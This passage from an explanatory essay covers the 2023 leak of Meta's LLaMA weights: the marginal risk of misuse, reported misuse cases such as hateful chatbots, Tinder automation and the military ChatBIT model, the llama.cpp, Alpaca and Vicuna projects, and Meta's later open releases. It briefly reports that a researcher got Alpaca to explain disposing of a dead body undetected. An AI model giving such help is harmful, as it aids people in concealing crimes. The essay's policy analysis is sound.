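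They had supported that last point with a paper arguing that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, to select the most gullible recipients. They stopped relying on it after Jenna Burrell, who had done years of research in Nigeria, objected that evidence from the ground did not support its argument. They also thought that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models, a view fairly close to Ladish's. They said that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months, but that malware written with open models and used in real attacks would count against open release.

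Their argument relies on what Kapoor, Narayanan and 23 co-authors later called marginal risk, the expected harm that a release adds to what people could already cause with other models and tools. The estimate depends on what the release is compared with. To judge Meta's original decision, one could compare the release with hosted access. To judge the leak alone, one has to compare it with a world in which about 4,000 approved researchers had LLaMA and everyone else had GPT-J and ChatGPT.

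Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps. The right-hand column below shows each step applied to phishing with the leaked model, as of 2023.

| Step | Phishing with leaked LLaMA |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Fraudsters use LLaMA to write personalised messages |
| Existing risk | They can already write messages by hand, use GPT-J or misuse ChatGPT |
| Existing defences | Email filters, which can catch messages whether a person or a machine wrote them |
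| Evidence of marginal risk | Predictions, but no documented wave in March 2023 |
| Ease of defending against new risks | Filters can improve, but Meta cannot monitor or withdraw the model |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Assumes that the cost of writing messages is not what limits fraud |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. The senators had cited such images, made with Stable Diffusion, as a warning about open models in general. The images were the best-documented harm in their letter, but LLaMA could not have made them because it produces only text.

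Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot handle dangers that nobody has thought of. Because of the second gap, it does not address Clark's argument. The 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta and staff of GitHub and Hugging Face, all companies with an interest in open release. That is a reason to check their conclusions, though the finding about sexual images did not favour those companies.

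### What people did with LLaMA

The senators' evidence of actual misuse was slight. They wrote that people had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. The experiment came from Alfredo Ortega, the software engineer behind the hate-speech chatbot on Discord, and Vice quoted him as wanting to find the smallest model "capable of arranging a date with a human". Participants would paste a match's messages into the bot and send back its replies, which was unfair to a match who thought a person was writing. But Vice's *People Trying to Use Facebook's Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches* reported that GPT-4 would also write text for Tinder profiles on request, so the experiment hardly needed LLaMA.

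The senators' other example was Alpaca, a Stanford model derived from LLaMA. Its makers took it down, which the senators attributed to incorrect information and troubling responses, though the headline of the article they cited also mentions rising costs. A university withdrawing a faulty demonstration is not an example of criminal misuse.

Ortega's Discord bot, BasedGPT, is a better example of something a hosted service would have tried to stop. Vice's *People Used Facebook's Leaked AI to Create a 'Based' Chatbot* reported that users asked it to rank people's ethnicities, and described the bot as built from the leak. Ortega maintained in *Runaway LLaMA* that the copy of LLaMA used was an approved one, in which case the bot did not depend on the leak. Other 4chan users also made hateful chatbots, some by adapting LLaMA and others with publicly available tools, according to GNET (2023), a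 research network that studies online extremism. LLaMA may have made these bots more fluent, but people who wanted one had other ways to make it.

In June 2023 the AI Incident Database recorded "Allie", a chatbot said to use LLaMA for sexual role-play that allegedly included rape and abuse. The entry relies on one newspaper report and lists the general public as the party harmed. A hosted model would probably have refused much of this role-play, so users did gain something from an unrestricted one. But an older open model could have written similar scenes, though less well, and an approved copy of LLaMA would have worked exactly as a leaked one did.

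Criminal services are harder to trace to a particular model. Kapoor and colleagues noted that sellers on the dark web were advertising tools for finding software flaws automatically, but said it was unclear whether these tools relied on open models. As of February 2024, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated such searches with open models.

The most serious case came to light in November 2024, when the Reuters story *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned a Meta model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 military dialogues to build ChatBIT, a tool meant for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. A Meta official said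 any use of the company's models by the Chinese army was unauthorised.

Whether the leak could have mattered depends on which Meta model the ChatBIT researchers used, and the accounts conflict. Pomfret and Pang called it Llama 2 13B but dated its release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 was released. The copy of their story in Pakistan Today has "an earlier Llama 13B" instead. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also wrote Llama 2, but described a model trained on one trillion tokens and cited the February 2023 paper, both of which fit the original LLaMA-13B. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) also names Llama 2. If the researchers used the original, they may well have had a leaked copy, but they did not need one, because anyone could download Llama 2 by the time they published in 2024.

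ChatBIT's usefulness is also uncertain. Cheung reported that it beat Vicuna-13B, a derivative of LLaMA, on measures of translation and summary quality, and that it correctly answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that Vicuna got wrong. One would expect a model tuned on military dialogues to beat a general chatbot at military questions. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. Fortune (2024) was sceptical of its impact because a 13-billion-parameter model was by then far from the cutting edge.

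Pineau, speaking for Meta, dismissed the 100,000 dialogues as "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens in most training sets. But the dialogues were used for fine-tuning, which needs far less data than the original training. Touvron and colleagues had themselves found that brief fine-tuning raised LLaMA-65B's MMLU score from 63.4 to 68.9 per cent.

Other Chinese defence research clearly resulted from Meta's later decision to publish the weights of Llama 2, not from the leak. Cheung described work at the state aircraft maker AVIC that used Llama 2 to plan the jamming of enemy radar. In one simulation, it improved the scores of the jamming strategies by 25 to 31 per cent.

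### How much the lack of visible harm proves

None of these cases shows serious harm that required the leaked copy. But they came to light because Ortega ran a Discord server and the Chinese researchers published papers. A fraudster running LLaMA on a home computer would not publicize it. Misuse of hosted models is easier to discover because their developers can monitor it, so a simple count of known cases would make open models look safer than they are.

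In March 2023, Salganik asked whether malicious use might be harder to detect than other uses. The reply was that this was possible but implausible, since programs that recognise machine-written text work fairly well on large collections, even though they often misjudge single items. That answer is reasonable for propaganda on social media, where researchers can collect the posts, but less so for private messages, which researchers rarely see.

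The lack of reported misuse is better evidence against Ladish's "loads" of spam than against a modest amount of well-aimed fraud, because spam on that scale is more likely to have been documented. If a given kind of misuse would have been documented with probability q, finding no reports multiplies the odds that it happened by 1 − q. For illustration, q might be 0.9 for large-scale propaganda, so the lack of reports would cut the odds to a tenth. For fraud against scattered individuals, q might be 0.2, and the odds would fall by only a fifth.

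LLaMA's record is an even weaker guide to later models. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, LLaMA-65B solved 23.7 per cent at the first attempt, so it was unlikely to help a competent malware author much. The open-weight models of 2026 are far more capable and could help with tasks at which LLaMA failed. Kapoor and colleagues found a low risk from automated searches for software flaws, but only on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

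## Did the leak lead to the open release of Llama 2?

On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially. The leak may have influenced that decision, since Meta's leaders had spent those months watching what people did with LLaMA. But some people at Meta had already wanted to publish the weights before the leak, and the company also had business reasons to do so.

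### What outsiders built

On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published *llama.cpp* (2023), a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. Gerganov wrote that it "was hacked in an evening" and might not work.

Gerganov's llama.cpp could run LLaMA on a laptop because it rounded each of the model's 16-bit weights to 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values. The 6.7 billion weights of LLaMA-7B then take up about 3.4 gigabytes, and the file also holds scaling factors that convert the rounded values back to approximate weights. On 11 March, the software developer Willison (2023) reported in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* that the model shrank to 4 gigabytes and ran on his laptop. Willison (2026) later wrote that Gerganov's effect on running models at home was hard to overstate.

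On 13 March a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that follows instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, described how they made it:

1. They took 175 examples of instructions and answers that people had written.
2. They gave these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it produce 52,000 more. This cost less than $500.
3. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the new examples for three hours on eight rented GPUs, for less than $100.

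Five of the student authors then compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised even the judges, but the test was small and they had built Alpaca themselves.

Taori and colleagues published the data and the recipe but did not at first publish the weights. When they took down their online demonstration, they cited hosting costs and inadequate content filters. According to a May 2023 article in the NZ Herald, Stanford researcher Moussa Doumbouya got the system to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught. Doumbouya told colleagues that distributing the system publicly would be like "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store".

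Vicuna followed on 30 March, from a group at five universities. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes fine-tuning LLaMA-13B, for around $300, on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The group asked GPT-4 to grade both models' answers to 80 questions. Vicuna scored 638 points and ChatGPT 693, so the group's headline claim was that Vicuna had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. The group called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics answers.

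The Vicuna group published its weights in a form meant to respect Meta's licence. LMSYS's *FastChat* explains that users downloaded only the difference between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, and had to add it to their own copy of LLaMA. Stanford later released Alpaca's weights the same way. After the leak, anyone could find the LLaMA weights needed to reconstruct either model.

These projects did not all depend on the leak. The Alpaca and Vicuna teams were academics, whom Meta had invited to apply for the weights, so they could have worked from approved copies. The leak mattered more to the projects' users, because most of the people who ran llama.cpp at home would not have qualified for access.

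### The Google memo

On 4 May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google document under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat here is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. Fortune (2023) named the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, and reported that the document had appeared inside Google in early April.

Sernau argued that the leak had given outsiders their first really capable model, and that they were now improving it faster than Google could improve its own. The main reason was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W, while LoRA keeps W fixed, trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA as the new matrix. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers.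 With 8 columns in B and 8 rows in A, LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in W. One developer, Eric Wang, used LoRA to reproduce Alpaca's training within hours on a single graphics card.

People could also stack LoRA updates, so improvements accumulated. Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good, and advised Google to publish the weights of some small models. Sernau called Meta "the one clear winner" because outsiders were working on its design for free, and Meta could use that work in its own products.

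The memo's evidence was weaker than its tone suggested. Sernau dated llama.cpp to 18 March, eight days late, and Vicuna to 19 March, eleven days early, and he conceded that Vicuna's evaluation was suspect. The outsiders had also relied on the closed laboratories, since both Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on the output of OpenAI's models. They relied on Meta's spending too, because adapting a strong model took far less computing than making one. By LMSYS's figures, Meta used 135,000 GPU-hours to train LLaMA-13B, whereas fine-tuning it into Vicuna took eight GPUs one day, or 192 GPU-hours.

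SemiAnalysis itself disagreed with the memo. So did Stratechery's May 2023 analysis, *Meta Open Sources Another AI Model*, which objected that whether a company has a moat depends on its business. Small differences in quality matter a great deal to a company that sells access to its models, and training with human feedback was expensive for volunteers to copy. Sernau's prediction about customers has not held up well. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that companies selling controlled access increasingly dominated the American market and had earned more revenue than Meta had from Llama.

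### Three explanations for the open release

LeCun's account gives the leak the largest role. He told Goldman in 2024 that the demand for the leaked model surprised him and other leaders. People wrote to him, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, urging Meta to open it, and the leaders held weekly calls on what to do with the next version. Some executives objected that Meta could never charge for a product that customers were used to getting free, or that someone might use it "to go on a hacking spree". By midsummer Zuckerberg had decided to go ahead, and LeCun recalled him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

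Both the timing and the terms of the Llama 2 release are what we would expect if LeCun is right. Meta restricted access to LLaMA in February and became more open after the leak. The most important change in July was permission for commercial use, which a company could not get by downloading the leaked weights.

But LeCun was recalling events from sixteen months earlier. By the time he spoke, Llama's success had made the decision look wise, and he had argued for openness throughout. The weekly calls are also weaker evidence than they appear. The New York Times reported that in late January, before Meta released LLaMA, Zuckerberg had announced weekly executive meetings on AI. The leak may have changed the agenda of meetings that would have taken place anyway.

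A simpler but incomplete explanation is that Meta's researchers had always wanted openness and eventually got it. Before the leak, the Paris team had asked to release its model as open source. LeCun also told Goldman that his first question when Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013 was whether Facebook would open-source its work. Some of this evidence relies on insiders' memories, but Meta also had a record of publishing models, including Galactica in 2022. Still, the same researchers had to accept a restricted release in February, so their wishes alone cannot explain why Meta published the weights in July.

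The third explanation is that Meta wanted to weaken rivals that sold access to their models. If so, we would expect generous terms for most users and restrictions aimed at large competitors, and Llama 2's licence had both. This explanation is also the best documented, because Zuckerberg explained Meta's business interest to investors on 26 April, before the final decision. In the transcript published by Rev (2023), he pointed out that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sell cloud computing. It therefore lost little by sharing its basic tools, and gained if the rest of the industry adopted and improved them. His example was PyTorch, Meta's free software for building AI models, which had become an industry standard. He said that only researchers had access to LLaMA and that he hoped to make much of Meta's later work "even more open than that".

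Zuckerberg was describing a benefit to Meta, but outside analysts saw the release more harshly, as a way to hurt its competitors. Andrew Cornwall of the research firm Forrester told Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, that an open model would "make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price". The two motives are hard to separate because the same release serves both.

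The investor call also suggests that Zuckerberg was leaning towards openness nearly three months before Llama 2 came out. Before the release, he told an interviewer that Meta had put off deciding on commercial use for the first version, and that the question for the next version was how to release it. The summer debates may have been more about the terms of an open release than about whether to have one. But he made both statements after the leak, so neither shows what he would have done without it.

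The leak probably made the release earlier and broader, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause. Meta already had researchers who favoured openness and a business that could afford to give models away. In February, its lawyers' fears had been enough to prevent an open release. By July the weights had been public for months, Meta had already taken the blame, and the feared wave of misuse had not appeared. Without the leak, academics with approved copies would still have shown that LLaMA was useful, but Meta would have heard much less from hobbyists and businesses. ChatGPT's success also pushed Meta towards an earlier and broader release, and its effect can't be separated from the leak's on the available evidence.

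### How the terms changed

| | LLaMA, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Not allowed | Free for most companies |
| Companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Not allowed, as for everyone else | Must ask Meta for a licence |
| Guidance on use | Model card with warnings | Acceptable-use policy |
| Tuned chat version | None | Yes, trained with human feedback |
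| Published safety work | Standard tests of bias, toxicity and truthfulness | Also red-teaming by Meta staff and outsiders |
| Sizes released (billions of weights) | 7, 13, 33 and 65 | 7, 13 and 70 |
| Access | Application, judged case by case | Short form, with quick approval |

The 700-million threshold applied to a company's users in June 2023, the month before the release. Robison named Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat as services that it probably covered. A start-up that grew past the threshold later would not have needed a special licence, so the clause restricted only companies that were already that large. Stratechery had suggested a similar licence two months earlier, one that would keep most of the benefits of open source but stop the big cloud companies from taking Meta's business.

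Meta also barred users from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. OpenAI had a comparable rule against using its models to build competitors, which was one reason Stanford limited Alpaca to academic research. Meta had gained much from people experimenting freely with LLaMA, but it now forbade some of the same experiments if they would improve another company's model. The ban also affected safety researchers, who could not use Llama 2's answers to train a safer version of a model outside the Llama family.

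According to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use*, the acceptable-use policy prohibited illegal uses, harassment, deception and fraud. Meta could not enforce this on someone's home computer any better than it could enforce LLaMA's licence. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers so that developers can correct them, had more practical effect, because it changed how the chat version behaved for anyone who did not retrain it. Meta withheld a fourth model, with 34 billion weights, because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. In Meta's own tests, that model's chat version was also less safe than the other sizes. Meta evidently still thought it should hold some weights back, but it now based that decision on the model's readiness instead of the applicant's suitability.

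Meta kept the application form for Llama 2, but it was an application in name only. One applicant received access about twenty minutes after submitting it and did not have to state a purpose. Al-Dahle (2023), in *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2*, reported more than 150,000 download requests in the first week. Meta could not use the form to select trustworthy people at that scale, but it still made each user accept the licence, which would help Meta in a dispute with a company that broke the terms. It also gave Meta a count of interested users to publicise. A leak no longer mattered, because the licence let people pass on copies with the terms attached.

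### Meta's releases from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models. The passages Goldman quotes are mostly about Meta's interests. Zuckerberg wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system because he had seen Apple and Google set rules for Meta's apps. He also wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", whereas it would for companies that sell access. This matches what he told investors in April 2023 and further supports the business explanation.

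He had never promised to open everything. Before Llama 2, he had said that Meta would have to reconsider opening models as they got closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A year after the essay, he set out his plans for superintelligence in a memo that did not mention open source, as Quartz noted.

In April 2026 Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, and kept its weights private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that month that Meta planned to open some versions of its new models. It also reported that Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had hired to help lead its AI work, had indicated that some of the largest would stay proprietary. On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models trained on Muse Spark's output and small enough to run on a laptop. In another long essay that day, Zuckerberg argued, according to Nolan, that a handful of companies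 should not control powerful AI and that American open models had to compete with Chinese ones.

Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It runs on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. The weights fit only if each takes about one byte or less, so the compression that hobbyists used to get LLaMA onto laptops is now part of an official launch. Meta lists llama.cpp among the software for running it.

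Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company published the weights to let everyone have advanced AI and to help safety research across the field. Meta does not list the leak or competition with closed rivals as a reason. It acknowledges that open weights raise their own concerns, and says it gave the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's framework for severe risks. Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon", so on launch day outsiders had only the model card to check. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which is closer to Llama 2's approach than to unrestricted open source.

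Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported Wang as saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Zuckerberg had recently suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, and that objection also applies to Muse Wonder. Wang's reasons may be sincere, but a company trying to win customers with its best model would also have a commercial motive to keep it closed.

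### Do companies still give weights only to researchers?

Meta lets anyone download two of its 2026 models, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, but keeps Muse Wonder within the company. Other large companies do something similar. Axios reported that Alibaba, which has long published open weights, had kept its most powerful new Qwen models proprietary. A researcher-only release like LLaMA's now looks unusual for a general-purpose language model from a large company.

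Researcher-only release has not disappeared entirely. In November 2024 Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, but offered the weights only to academics who applied, for non-commercial use. A specialised scientific model attracts fewer casual users than a chatbot, so its weights may be less likely to leak. Mistral also shared its early-access model selectively, though with customers instead of researchers.

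A company can also restrict how a model is used rather than who receives it. In May 2023, two months after the leak, Meta released ImageBind, a model that links images, sound and other data, under a non-commercial licence. Stratechery called it Meta's fourth AI release in a few months, each under a different licence, and said the variety suggested that the company had not yet worked out how to benefit from openness.

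### Where later arguments cite the leak

Both sides of the policy debate have cited the leak as evidence, mostly about whether a developer can control a model once others have the weights. The senators thought it showed that Meta had been careless, and they asked in the U.S. Senate letter how Meta was changing its practices in response to LLaMA's "unrestrained availability". Sernau concluded instead that Google's control over how people used its models was "a fiction", because anyone with bad intentions could choose a freely available one. Cornwall made a milder case for openness, telling Robison that with Llama 2, researchers and businesses had "no need to hunt down illicit models".

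Much of the wider debate did not depend on the leak. OpenAI had already provoked the argument over open and closed research in 2019 by holding back GPT-2, although Guzman's headline in March 2023 credited the leak with awakening it. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice-president, asked in NZ Herald where publishing AI code could "lead to misuse", a question that applied to any open release. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, told Goldman that it was not appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions", which is an objection to what Meta published deliberately. Zuckerberg's later arguments about Apple, Chinese competitors and concentrated power do not depend on the leak either.

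Some later accounts omit the leak. In a 2026 summary of Meta's history, Nolan dated the launch of the "open-weight Llama family" to February 2023, when Meta was giving the weights only to approved applicants.
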